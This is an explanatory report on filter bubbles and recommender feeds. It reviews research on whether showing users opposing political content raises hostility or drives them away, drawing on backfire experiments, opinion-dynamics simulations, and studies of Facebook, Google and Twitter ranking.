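# Filter bubbles and hostility: what happens when feeds recommend content that users oppose

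## What are filter bubbles, opposing content and disengagement?

A filter bubble is a narrowing of what a person sees online that results from personalised selection. The term comes from a long argument about recommender systems, the software that selects and orders the items in a user's feed on services such as Facebook, X, YouTube and TikTok. Because this software learns from past behaviour, many people fear that it shows users more and more of what they already like and believe, and that people who never see the other side's arguments will come to misunderstand and dislike one another. A common remedy is to show users more opposing content, meaning content that argues for a view the user rejects or comes from the political side the user opposes. Critics expect this to make people angrier or make them leave.

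The two parts of that definition usually coincide. But a Republican senator's post about a county fair comes from the other side for a Democratic reader, even though it doesn't argue for anything. A Democratic economist's case against rent control comes from the same reader's own side but may argue for a view the reader rejects. Researchers often sort content by source because an outlet's politics are easier to establish than the argument of every post, so much of what they count as opposing content contains little argument. Like-minded content, by contrast, comes from sources that share the user's political side.

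### Where the idea came from

The worry about filter bubbles is older than social media feeds. In *Democracy and the Internet*, written when personalising a newscast still meant picking topics from a website's menu, the American law professor Cass Sunstein (2001) warned about the "Daily Me", Nicholas Negroponte's term for a news package in which the reader has chosen every component in advance. Sunstein argued that such a package removes two things a diverse society needs: encounters with material people would not have chosen, including opinions they may find quite irritating, and experiences that most citizens have in common. In his account, the general newspaper provided both, because someone leafing through it would come across a story about Germany or an editorial by a writer whose views they abhorred. He also feared that like-minded people who talk mainly to each other drift toward more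 extreme versions of their original opinions.

The activist Eli Pariser named this worry the "filter bubble" around 2010 and published a book about it in 2011. In an interview for The Marginalian's *The Filter Bubble* (2011), he described the bubble as "the personal universe of information that you live in online". After reading a Google blog post announcing that search was now personalised for everyone, he and a friend tried the same search and got almost entirely different results. In Sunstein's version readers build the narrow newspaper themselves, whereas in Pariser's the software builds it from their clicks, mostly without their noticing.

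Pariser's example of what gets lost was news about the war in Afghanistan, which few people click on. That is a gap in subject matter rather than in political viewpoint. Both men conflated two things that need separate names. Viewpoint diversity is the range of political positions in a feed. Topic variety is the range of subjects, genres or creators in it, whatever their politics. A feed of cooking, football and ten conservative commentators has plenty of topic variety but hardly any viewpoint diversity. An experiment that increases one provides little evidence about the effects of the other.

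Many writers use "echo chamber" and "filter bubble" to mean the same thing. The Reuters Institute's literature review, *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation*, uses an older definition of an echo chamber as an enclosed media space that magnifies the messages inside it and insulates them from rebuttal. People may enter such a space by choice. The review treats a filter bubble as an echo chamber created mainly by ranking algorithms, without any active choice by the user. It also notes that data from a single platform cannot show that anyone is in an echo chamber, because the term concerns everything a person reads and watches.

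Researchers have not kept to these distinctions. In *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research*, Hartmann, Wang and colleagues (2024) reviewed 129 studies and found that the results depended heavily on the method. Studies of who connects with whom on a platform tended to support the echo chamber hypothesis, while surveys and other studies of people's wider media use tended to challenge it. It is therefore still unclear whether feeds hide opposing content, and recommending more of it may be a remedy for a problem of uncertain size.

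### How a feed puts posts in order

Most large platforms use engagement-based ranking, which orders the feed by how likely the user is to engage with each item. Engagement means recorded reactions, such as clicks, likes, shares, replies and time spent. Platforms use it because it gives them feedback on every post. A company may care about satisfied customers or advertising revenue next year, but the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* explains that nobody has a good way to connect those goals with the choice of one post at one moment.

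The system first collects candidate posts. If there are very many, it uses a quick, rough method to cut them to a few hundred. For each candidate, it then estimates the probability of each possible reaction, mainly from how people with a similar record responded to similar posts. It multiplies each probability by a weight the company has set for that reaction, adds up the results, and sorts the posts by the total. X has published this formula for its "For You" feed. In the May 2026 version, blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights, so a post that is likely to provoke them ranks lower.

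As a hypothetical example, suppose a like has a weight of 1, a reply 20 and a block −50. Among a thousand users similar to the one in question, a like-minded post would draw ten likes and one reply, for a score of 30. An opposing post would draw two likes, four replies and one block, for a score of 2 + 80 − 50 = 32. The opposing post would narrowly win because people argue with it. One more block per thousand users would lower its score to −18, and the feed would no longer show it. The same formula can therefore promote or demote opposing content, depending on the weights and on how users react.

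The ranking code that Twitter, now X, published in 2023 weighted a reply dozens of times as heavily as a like, according to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. A formula of this kind gives a furious reply the same score as a friendly one.

After scoring posts, platforms usually spread out those from the same source. X lowers the scores of additional posts by an author who has already appeared in the feed, and Meta tries not to show several posts from the same Page or Group in a row on Facebook. Both adjustments add variety by showing more creators, but neither depends on a post's politics. Bridging-based ranking instead orders a feed by approval from people who usually disagree with each other.

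### How opposing content reaches a user

Opposing content can enter a feed because the user chose its source, because a friend posted or shared it, or because the algorithm inserted it from an account the user does not follow. Facebook first ranks what Meta calls connected content, which is posts from friends and from the Pages and Groups a user has followed or joined, and then mixes in recommendations. According to the June 2026 version of Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, the system picks these recommendations from public posts by predicting what the user will find interesting or engage with. X also draws on followed accounts, and it searches the rest of the platform for posts similar to those the user has engaged with.

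The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes how feeds have shifted over two decades, from showing sources that users chose, to showing posts that friends reshared, and then toward showing mostly posts that an algorithm chose. Real feeds mix all three, and TikTok's main page is the best-known example of a feed chosen mostly by an algorithm.

How opposing content reaches people probably affects how they respond. Someone who follows a conservative columnist out of curiosity has chosen to see posts that may be irritating and can easily unfollow. When a cousin posts about the same subject, the relationship may soften the disagreement or make it more painful, and unfriending the cousin can strain the relationship. When a platform inserts a stranger's post, the user hasn't chosen to see it and has no relationship with the person who wrote it. Experiments that ask people to follow an account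 test something different from experiments that change a platform's recommendations, so results from one may not apply to the other.

### What counts as hostility, and what counts as leaving

The word "polarization" covers at least two things. In attitude polarization, opinions on issues move toward the extremes. Affective polarization is dislike of the other political side, usually measured against liking for one's own. Bliuc, Bouguettaya and Felise (2021) review the research on both in *Online Intergroup Polarization Across Political Fault Lines* and argue that they belong to one process. The two can still change in opposite directions. The Reuters Institute review found that disagreement over issues has declined in many countries over the long run, while dislike between the sides has risen in some of them. Uncivil behaviour, such as insults and threats, is a further outcome that concerns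 what people do rather than what they think or feel.

Disengagement covers an equally varied set of behaviors, from scrolling past a post to deleting an account. In this report, we always specify which one we mean.

| Outcome | What changes | How researchers usually measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude polarization | Opinions on issues become more extreme | Survey questions on policies |
| Affective polarization | The other side becomes less liked, relative to one's own | Ratings of parties or their supporters |
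| Uncivil behaviour | Users write more insults, slurs or threats | Human or automatic coding of comments |
| Skipping an item | The user scrolls past | Clicks and viewing time |
| Cutting a tie | The user unfollows, unfriends, mutes or blocks | Platform records |
| Using the platform less | Visits become shorter or rarer, or stop | Time spent, return visits, closed accounts |
| Withdrawing from political talk | The user stops posting or arguing about politics | Counts of political posts, survey questions |

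A study can easily find an effect on one row of this table and none on another. For example, people can be persuaded on a tax and still dislike the party that proposed it. Averages also hide changes in small groups. If opposing posts provoke 20 users in 1,000 to write abuse, and those users' ratings of the other side fall by ten points on a 100-point scale, a moderator will notice the comments, but the average rating will fall by only a fifth of a point. Users who scroll past every opposing post give it little chance to change their feelings, so if a study finds no change in dislike, the content may have been harmless or hardly anyone may have read it. The angriest users may also be the ones who quit the platform or the study, which would make those who remain look calmer than the whole group was.

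*A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* (Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues, 2022) shows the same divergence across a wider body of evidence. It collected 496 articles and examined the outcomes separately. Digital media use tended to go together with more diverse news exposure, but also with more polarization and online hate. Diverse exposure alone is therefore not evidence of good relations between the sides.

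### Reading the numbers

The standard measure of affective polarization is the feeling thermometer, a survey scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) on which people rate a group. Suppose a Democrat rates Democrats 75 and Republicans 30, a gap of 45 points. After a month of Republican posts in her feed, she rates them 75 and 27. The gap is now 48, so her affective polarization has risen by three points. If her rating of Democrats had also fallen to 72, the gap would still be 45, even though she feels colder toward Republicans. So it helps to know whether a study reports the gap or only the rating of the other side. It also matters whether the question is about politicians or voters, since Bliuc and colleagues note that people dislike the other party's politicians more than its voters.

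Measured against the national trend, a three-point effect equals a little over five years of change. In *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2024) calculated that the average American partisan rated the two parties 27.4 points apart in 1978 and 56.3 points apart in 2020. A straight line fitted to all their American surveys rises by 0.56 points a year. Ratings of the other party fell slightly faster, so colder feelings toward opponents account for the entire increase.

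The comparison shows only the size of the effect. The trend lasted four decades, whereas an effect measured on the last day of an experiment may be gone a month later. The comparison also uses the American trend, which was the steepest rise among the twelve countries in the study. In six of the countries, the gap shrank.

Random assignment means that chance decides which participants get the changed feed. The groups are therefore alike on average beforehand, and a later difference between them that is too large to be luck comes from the feed. An effect in standard deviations (SD) is the difference between the groups divided by the typical spread of the measure across people, which makes results from different scales comparable. In the 1978 American data, one SD of the thermometer gap was 26.7 points, so an effect of 0.1 SD would be roughly 2.7 points, or nearly five years of trend. The conversion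 is approximate because the spread differs from sample to sample.

Random assignment matters here because people who already see a lot of opposing content are unlikely to be typical. They may be unusually tolerant or unusually argumentative, and either trait would distort a simple comparison with everyone else. Of the articles that Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues examined for causal evidence, only 24 provided it, and some of those used statistical methods instead of an experiment.

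### The two claims

The first objection to the remedy is that opposing content increases hostility. This can be tested by measuring whether people who see more of it come to dislike the other side more, or write more abuse, than they would have with their usual feed. The strong version of the objection predicts backfire, meaning that opposing content strengthens the view or dislike it was meant to soften. A finding of no change would disappoint supporters of the remedy, but it would not be backfire.

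Their other claim is that opposing content drives users away. The consequences depend on how users disengage. If people skip opposing posts, recommending them is a weak remedy. If they unfollow the friends who share such posts, they lose some of the contact the recommendations were meant to create. If they stop talking about politics, they leave the discussion to people who enjoy arguing. A company will worry most about people using the platform less, which is also the hardest of these outcomes to detect by scoring posts individually.

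## Why might opposing content make people hostile, and why might it not?

In a 1944 study of how voters make up their minds, Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet noticed a few cases of backfire, or "boomerangs", in which people took offence at a message and shifted away from the view it promoted. Psychologists and political scientists have since proposed reasons why this might happen often, but others have tried to reproduce it and mostly failed. The early experiments measured opinions and factual beliefs rather than dislike of opponents, so they are more relevant to attitude polarization than to hostility.

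### The case for backfire

In motivated reasoning, a wish to reach a particular conclusion affects how a person weighs the evidence. In one form, called biased assimilation, people accept evidence for their own view at face value and look for faults in evidence against it. Someone who treats balanced evidence this way will count more of it for their own side and may end up more convinced than before.

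Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, tested this on college students who supported or opposed the death penalty. Each student read about two supposed studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters crime and the other that it does not. Students on both sides found the study that agreed with them more convincing. After reading about both, supporters reported that they had become more favourable to the death penalty, and opponents reported that they had become less favourable.

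In *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, Edwards and Smith (1996) found that participants spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs, tried harder to refute them, and rated them as weaker. This is a problem for feeds that rank posts by engagement, because a reader who spends a long time on an opposing post may be trying to refute it.

Taber and Lodge (2006) give the most developed version of the theory in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*. They argue that a political name or topic arouses a feeling before any conscious thought, and that this feeling then guides the search for reasons, so people can try hard to be fair and still fail. They ran two experiments, with 126 and 136 students, on affirmative action and gun control. In one task, students chose eight of 16 arguments to read, knowing only which organisation each came from.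 In another, they rated four arguments on each side. The arguments came from real interest groups, and the researchers told students to be even-handed because they would have to explain the issue to other students.

Despite the instruction, participants sought out arguments from their own side and argued against opposing ones, and their attitudes became more extreme. The effect was largest among people who felt strongly and among those who knew most about politics, presumably because knowing more helped them think of counterarguments.

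The strength of this evidence depends partly on how researchers measure change. Lord and colleagues asked students whether their views had shifted, which people may misjudge. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) again found polarization in the changes people reported. But Taber and Lodge themselves called the 1979 evidence unconvincing, and noted that many attempts to find the effect by comparing attitudes before and after had failed. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that genuine polarization was "a real but infrequent outcome" of reading mixed evidence.

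Taber and Lodge did compare attitudes before and after, using six questions per issue. But their participants, like the students in 1979, saw material from both sides. Someone who reads four arguments for their own side and four against it may become more extreme because the supporting arguments were persuasive. That explanation is especially plausible for the task in which people chose what to read. When a recommender system adds opposing posts, it increases the material from only one side, and these experiments don't isolate the effect of doing that.

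*When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010) reported four experiments in which people read mock news articles containing a politician's misleading claim, some of which also included a correction. The corrections often failed to reduce the false belief in the ideological group they were aimed at, and in several cases they increased it, a result that made the "backfire effect" famous. For example, conservatives who read that Iraq had not possessed weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that it had.

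Another argument is that people resist opposing content to protect their standing in a group. The Cultural Cognition Project calls this "identity-protective reasoning", in which people credit or dismiss evidence according to the position that prevails in their group. A hunter who changes his mind about gun control may lose standing among his friends, while being right about national gun policy brings him almost no personal benefit. Casas, Menchen-Trevino and Wojcieszak (2022) explain in *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side* that opposing content may also remind people of the conflict between "us" and "them", and so make them feel colder toward the other side. This is the most direct route from opposing content to affective polarization, and experiments on death penalty statistics do not test it. If the identity argument is right, people should resist the same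 point less when it comes from someone on their own side.

### The case against backfire

The backfire effect for factual corrections has not held up well. Wood and Porter (2016), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, ran five experiments with more than 10,100 people and 52 issues, choosing polarized subjects on which backfire seemed most likely. No correction produced it. According to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), liberals moved toward the facts by more than chance would explain on 85% of issues, moderates on 96% and conservatives on 83%. Poynter (2016) reports that the researchers had found backfire in an earlier round on one topic out of 36, Iraqi weapons, and that even there the wording of the correction mattered.

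Other researchers have also failed to find or replicate backfire against corrections that challenge a person's worldview, and Swire-Thompson (2022) lists eight such papers. The positive results all came from subgroups of participants, which differed from study to study. Researchers who examine enough subgroups will find some odd results by chance, so this pattern is weak evidence for a general human tendency.

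People may accept a corrected fact more easily than an argument against a policy they support. Guess and Coppock (2018) therefore measured opinions as well as beliefs in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*. They ran three experiments, recording people's views beforehand and randomly assigning which information each person saw.

The gun control experiment had 2,122 participants from a nationally representative sample. It took place in June 2016, shortly after the mass shooting in Orlando, when emotions were strong. People saw charts from an invented study linking strict gun laws to less gun violence, charts linking them to more, or no charts. Views on specific policies hardly changed. But among people who had supported stricter laws, the charts against such laws lowered support from about 93% to 85%, even though the theory predicted that their support would strengthen.

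*Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)* gives a corrected count of 1,169 participants for the minimum wage study. Supporters of a higher minimum wage who watched two videos against it named a wage about $1.70 lower than similar people who watched one video from each side. Opponents who watched two videos in favour named a wage about 60 cents higher, although that estimate was less certain.

The last experiment reused the death penalty materials of Lord and colleagues, with updated dates and charts. The 686 participants each read two reports, in combinations that ranged from both favouring the death penalty to both opposing it. Participants who read two favourable reports supported the death penalty more than those who read two opposing ones. The difference on a seven-point scale was 0.68 points among people who already favoured the death penalty and 0.23 points among people who opposed it. Reading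 one report on each side, which had seemed to polarize students in 1979, did not detectably spread opinions further apart than reading two inconclusive reports.

Across the three experiments, 23 of 24 estimates showed people's views moving in the direction of the information, and the exception was too small to distinguish from zero. In the experiments where Guess and Coppock questioned people again at least ten days later, the effects were weaker but still present. They also looked for backfire among people with extreme views, where theory predicts it, and separately among Democrats, independents and Republicans. They found a hint of it only among people who considered gun control unimportant, and that hint disappeared once they allowed for the number of groups they had tested.

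These averages could still hide a few people who moved the other way. In the minimum wage experiment, some pairs of videos widened the spread of opinions. Backfire would do this, but so would everyone moving toward the evidence, with some people moving much further than others. The settings were also calm. Taber and Lodge had suspected that "cold" arguments fail to arouse partisan feeling, and Guess and Coppock concede that evidence might push people apart where the two sides routinely insult each other.

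The findings on biased assimilation can hold even if opposing evidence doesn't backfire. A reader may judge an opposing study to be poor, spend ten minutes attacking it, and still end up a little less certain than before. The two sides can also stay as far apart as they were without any backfire. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty both shifted their views on whether it deters crime by about one point in the direction of what they read. If both groups read the same reports, they would move in the same direction by about the same amount.

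When people do react to content in opposite ways, they need not be trying to protect their beliefs. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, simulated agents that aimed only at accuracy but had no record of how reliable their sources were. When such an agent hears that the Earth is flat, it becomes very slightly more inclined to believe it and also trusts the speaker less. Two agents with different starting beliefs can therefore form opposite views of the same source. If one of them decides that the source is usually wrong, the source's next claim will push the two agents' beliefs apart.

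Opposing content may also correct false beliefs about opponents. Suppose a Democrat thinks that most Republicans want to abolish every environmental rule. Posts by Republicans who want fewer rules but clean rivers might make her less alarmed by Republicans, even if she opposes their policies as much as before. *Understanding dynamics of polarization via multiagent social simulation* (Haque, Ajmeri and Singh, 2023) cites work by the political scientist Diana Mutz, who found that disagreement within people's social networks makes them more aware of legitimate reasons for opposing views. A feed may do this less well than a circle of acquaintances. If engagement-based ranking favors posts by the angriest Republicans, it could reinforce her fears.

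### Attraction and repulsion as a formula

The same reader could become hostile after seeing some opposing posts but not others, depending on how far each post is from the reader's own view. This is roughly the idea behind social judgment theory, which the psychologists Muzafer Sherif and Carl Hovland developed. According to the theory, people move toward positions they find acceptable and away from those they find objectionable, and they are uncommitted on positions in between.

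A simple formula captures the main idea. Place opinions on a scale from −1 (far left) to 1 (far right). A reader at x who sees a post at y moves by

m(1 − d/t)(y − x)

where d is the distance between reader and post, t is the distance at which attraction turns into repulsion, and m sets how strongly people respond. When d is smaller than t, the first bracket is positive and the reader moves toward the post. When d is larger, the bracket is negative and the reader moves away.

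If m = 0.1 and t = 0.8, a left-leaning reader at −0.5 who sees a moderately conservative post at 0.1, which is 0.6 away, moves by 0.1 × (1 − 0.75) × 0.6 = +0.015, slightly to the right. A strongly conservative post at 0.7 is 1.2 away and moves the reader by 0.1 × (1 − 1.5) × 1.2 = −0.06, further to the left. One strongly conservative post therefore cancels four moderate ones, so if more than a fifth of the opposing posts in this reader's feed are strongly conservative, adding more of the same mix makes the reader more extreme.

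These numbers are illustrative, not estimates, but they show how much the result depends on t. For a more tolerant reader with t = 1.6, the post at 0.7 would produce a move of +0.03, twice the original reader's response to the moderate post. Attraction peaks at an intermediate distance, half of t, because nearer posts leave little room to move and more distant ones have less pull. Repulsion keeps growing with distance. For the reader with t = 0.8, the strongest possible attraction is 0.02 per post, but a post at the far right end of the scale would repel that reader by about 0.13.

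### What the models predict for a more diverse feed

A feed affects many people at once, and they also influence one another. In August 2026, Araújo simulated this in *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model*, using 200 agents with opinions between −1 and 1. The model is "multiplex" because the agents meet in two layers, a physical space where they encounter their neighbours and a platform that shows each agent ten others. The agents' attention is limited, so time on the platform replaces time with neighbours.

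Araújo first modelled influence as attraction only. Agents moved toward opinions less than 0.3 away from their own and ignored the rest. When they met only their neighbours and rarely moved around, they settled into about seven separate clusters of opinion. When they gave 20 to 30% of their attention to random agents, regardless of those agents' opinions, the number of clusters fell to between three and four. A feed that favoured similar opinions kept the clusters apart and hid the disagreement from the agents in them. Under these assumptions, a more diverse feed helps, as critics of filter bubbles argue.

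Araújo then added repulsion. Agents still moved toward opinions less than 0.3 from their own and ignored those between 0.3 and 0.9 away, but they now moved away from more distant ones. These three zones replace the smooth change in the formula above. With 60% of attention on the platform, every feed produced two opposed camps, but the feed that didn't take opinion into account drove them furthest apart.

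| What the feed favours | Share of the feed from the other camp, with the camps at −0.6 and 0.6 | Final variance of opinions (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Similar opinions | 0.8% | 0.66 |
| Nothing (ignores opinion) | 50% | 0.98 |
| Opinions about 0.8 away, to stir controversy | 99.8% | 0.89 |

A variance of 1 means that half the population is at each end of the scale. The controversy-seeking feed separates the camps fastest at first. Once the camps are more than 1.6 apart, however, they are well past the distance the feed favors, and it shows fewer opposing posts than the neutral feed does.

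Once the camps have formed at −y and y, posts from an agent's own camp have no effect, because everyone there already agrees. Posts from the other camp are 2y away and repel the agent. Each camp therefore moves outward at a speed of 2ληpy in the simulation's units, where λ is the share of attention on the platform, η is the strength of repulsion and p is the share of the feed that comes from the other camp. With λ = 0.6, η = 0.4 and y = 0.6, the speed is 0.144 under the neutral feed and about 0.002 under the similarity feed. The similarity feed delays the separation by hiding the other camp, although in this simplified version of the model it never reverses the separation.

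In both versions, a more diverse feed exposes people to opinions they would otherwise miss. Some of this contact reunites clusters that had drifted apart if people move toward the opinions they encounter, but contact across the divide pushes the camps further apart if people move away from them. The feed changes only the number of contacts, and readers' psychology determines whether each one helps or harms, so no simulation can settle whether diversity is a good remedy.

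Araújo compares the repulsive version of the model with the Twitter bot experiment of Bail and colleagues, in which Republicans became more conservative after a month of liberal posts. However, Araújo did not fit the model to those or any other data. The model also assumes that showing someone a post is enough to influence them, whereas real users can scroll past. Other models with repulsion produce different results. Haque and colleagues built their simulation on social judgment theory and found that showing agents more congenial posts increased polarization. Their agents also responded to approval and disapproval from others, so the two simulations differ in more than the feed. In one earlier model that Araújo reviews, mild random nudges toward the other side reduced polarization, but excessive ones increased it.

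### Does repulsion exist in the laboratory?

Takács, Flache and Mäs (2016) tested the assumption directly in *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts*. In earlier experiments, participants had seen opposing opinions from outsiders together with more extreme opinions from their own group, so they might have moved toward their group rather than away from the outsiders. The researchers wanted to rule out this explanation.

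In the first study, 89 sociology students at the University of Groningen gave their opinions on 31 issues, each on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then showed each student one other person's opinion on one issue, with no other information about that person, and asked for the student's own opinion again. Repeating this with new people and issues produced 617 observations. The further away the other person's opinion was, the further students moved toward it, whereas the repulsion theory predicts that they would move away from the most distant opinions. The fitted curve implies a move of about 13 points toward someone 60 points away. Students tended to move slightly away from people who already agreed with them almost exactly, which is also the reverse of what the theory predicts.

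The second study tested whether people shift their opinions away from those of someone they dislike. One hundred students interacted in anonymous pairs. In some rounds, the computer told a student that their partner studied a different subject, had betrayed them in a game of cooperation, or had sent them a stigmatizing message. After seeing the partner's opinion, 8.7% of students in these rounds moved away from it, compared with 7.4% in ordinary rounds, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In both kinds of round, about a third moved toward it and most did not move.

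This is good evidence against the idea that distance in opinion alone repels people, and it counts against using the repulsive model as a default. It is weaker evidence about the effect of dislike, because the attempt to create dislike barely worked. The average rating of the partner fell only from 60 to 57 on a 100-point scale, which is still warmer than neutral. Takács and colleagues also deliberately did not mention groups. In a political feed, names, flags and party labels show readers at once which side a post comes from, and if the argument from group identity is right, those are the conditions in which to expect hostility. There is field evidence for repulsion, but Araújo notes that the supporting study of real social networks was about teenagers' taste in clothes.

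The students' ratings of one another are more troubling for supporters of diverse feeds. In both studies, students liked a partner less the more they disagreed, even though they moved toward that partner's opinion. In the first study, the average rating stayed above neutral even when partners' opinions were far apart. In the ordinary rounds of the second, the fitted rating fell below neutral once their opinions were about 64 points apart.

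## Do feeds hide opposing content or push it at users?

The filter bubble argument assumes that recommender systems remove opposing content that users would otherwise see. Researchers can test this by comparing what a feed could have shown someone with what it did show. Studies of Facebook have mostly found that ranking removes a little opposing news and that users' friends and clicks also narrow what they read. More recent studies of X have found that engagement-based ranking adds posts that many users object to.

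### What Facebook's ranking removed

In *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (2015), Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, who all worked for Facebook, traced news about politics and world affairs through the site in the second half of 2014. They used records from 10.1 million American users who had stated a political leaning in their profiles. They scored each story by the average leaning of the people who shared it, so an "opposing" story was one popular with the other side.

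Friends made the largest difference for liberals. Only 24% of the stories their friends shared were opposing, compared with about 45% if the stories had come from random users. For conservatives, the share was 35% from friends and 40% from random users. Ranking had a smaller effect. An opposing story was 8% less likely than a like-minded one to appear in a liberal's feed, and 5% less likely in a conservative's. An 8% cut would lower the liberals' 24% to between 22 and 23%. When opposing stories did appear, liberals were 6% less likely to click on them than on like-minded ones, and conservatives were 17% less likely.

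The paper concluded that individual choices limited exposure more than algorithms did. But ranking reduced liberals' exposure to opposing stories slightly more than their own clicks did, so for them the conclusion holds only if choosing friends counts as an individual choice. Facebook also recommends friends, and Messing (2023) admitted in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* that the conclusion had ignored this influence. The users studied were also unusual in stating a political leaning, which only a quarter of active American adults on Facebook did, according to the team's follow-up article, *Ideologically diverse news, an agenda for future research* (2015).

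The later study *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) covered nearly all American Facebook users. It found that in mid-2020 the median user got 50.4% of their feed from like-minded friends, Pages and Groups, 14.7% from opposing ones, and the rest from sources with no clear leaning. About a fifth of users got more than three quarters of their feed from like-minded sources. These figures count all posts, not only political ones, which made up about 7% of the median user's feed.

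Those shares combine the effects of ranking and of having like-minded friends. González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*, tried to separate the two for 208 million American users during the 2020 election. They measured segregation on a scale from 0, when liberals and conservatives get their news from the same sources, to 1, when they have no sources in common. Segregation was higher in the political news that users saw than in the news they could have seen, and higher still in the news they engaged with. They also found a large set of sources that only conservatives consumed, with no liberal equivalent.

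Messing disputed the effect of ranking in *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023), a letter to *Science*. Segregation rose after ranking when the researchers scored whole websites, but not when they scored individual web pages. Scoring whole websites treats YouTube as one fairly moderate source, even though it hosts videos from the far left and the far right. González-Bailón and Lazer replied that the average for individual web pages hid opposite effects, because ranking increased segregation in posts from friends and Pages but greatly reduced it in posts from Groups. The cluster of news with an almost entirely conservative audience also grew after ranking under both scoring methods.

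Page-level scores are the better measure, so Messing is probably right that ranking had little effect on segregation overall. But even if the average effect is zero, ranking can still increase segregation for a user who belongs to no Groups. Facebook may also hold back opposing sources that people have chosen. The economist Ro'ee Levy found that it showed people fewer posts from opposing outlets they had subscribed to than from like-minded ones. González-Bailón and Lazer pointed out that Facebook has since added posts chosen purely by algorithm, so its current feed may behave differently.

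### What Google showed people

Pariser's original example was Google Search. *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (Robertson, Green and colleagues, 2022) examined what several hundred Americans saw there during the 2018 and 2020 elections. Participants installed a browser extension that saved the results pages as they appeared on screen. The researchers also recorded which results participants followed and which sites they visited overall.

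They gave each news site a score from −1, if only Democrats shared it on Twitter, to 1, if only Republicans did. The table shows how far apart the average strong Republican and the average strong Democrat were on this scale.

| News sites that people... | Gap in 2018 | Gap in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Saw in Google's results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Followed from those results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| Visited anywhere online | 0.206 | 0.134 |

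A gap of 0.134 is the distance between Fox News and Breitbart on this scale, while 0.037 is close to the distance between *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times*. Google therefore showed the two sides fairly similar news, and users chose more partisan news themselves. The small differences in the results came largely from people's search terms and characteristics such as age. This is good evidence against a filter bubble on Google in those years, but weaker evidence about feeds, where users type no query and the software can use only their past behaviour.

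### How ranking can promote what users oppose

*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes a simulation in which people engage only with content they agree with. In this simulation, a feed that ignores diversity drives opinions to the extremes. But people also engage with posts they find offensive or enraging, as the article notes. If they do this often enough, engagement-based ranking will show them more opposing content.

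Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological one in February 2023. They recruited 806 American users. Each user's browser copied the first ten posts of the ranked feed while an overlay hid the feed from view. At the same moment, the researchers collected the ten latest posts from accounts the user followed. Users then rated both sets of posts in random order. Because each person rated both sets, differences between people could not explain the results. The chronological set showed what users would have seen based only on their own choice of accounts.

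Users said which posts were political, which side they came from, and whether the author expressed hostility toward political opponents. The ranked feed contained more partisan posts from both sides, but the increase was larger for posts from the side the user opposed.

| Share of political posts | Latest posts from followed accounts | Twitter's ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| From the user's own side | 48% | 50% |
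| From the other side | 11% | 16% |
| Expressing anger | 52% | 62% |
| Expressing hostility toward opponents | 38% | 46% |

Ranking raised the share of opposing posts by almost half, with these mostly replacing moderate ones. It also raised the shares of angry and hostile posts. When the researchers had the language model GPT-4 label the posts instead, they got similar results.

Compared with chronological posts, posts in the ranked feed made users feel worse about the other side, by 0.17 SD, and slightly better about their own, by 0.08 SD. This doesn't show that the opposing posts were responsible, because the ranked feed contained hostile posts from both sides. A Democrat may feel colder toward Republicans after a Republican insults Democrats, but also after a fellow Democrat describes something outrageous that Republicans have done. Users gave these ratings immediately after reading each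 post, so the effect may not have lasted. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole.

The ratings also show that engagement was a poor guide to what people wanted. In Twitter's own experiments, people spent more time on the service with the ranked feed. But when asked whether they wanted to see posts like each one, users rated the ranked posts only 0.06 SD higher overall than the chronological ones, and they rated the ranked political posts 0.18 SD lower than the chronological political posts.

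However, giving users what they asked for would have shown them fewer opposing posts. Milli and colleagues ranked each person's twenty or so posts by those stated preferences and kept the top ten. Hostility fell, but mainly because the ranking removed posts from the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. The engagement algorithm had picked about half of the original posts, and more opposing posts might have made the top ten if the pool had included more polite ones.

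### One tilt, opposite effects on each side

Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, reanalysed the same data by account, using equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning users. They measured how strongly users who saw the same accounts tended to share a party, where 0 means no connection. The score was 0.15 in the chronological feed and 0.06 in the ranked one, so ranking made the two sides' feeds more alike. This was partly because both sides saw more of Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, whose posts reached 94 of the 376 users in the chronological feed and 179 in the ranked one.

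Right-leaning accounts gained visibility among Democrats, Republicans and independents. This advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for verification status, how agitating an account's posts were and whether Musk had replied to or shared them. They concluded that the algorithm probably favoured accounts because of their behaviour and Musk's attention, rather than conservative politics as such. Democratic users still saw more opposing content as a result.

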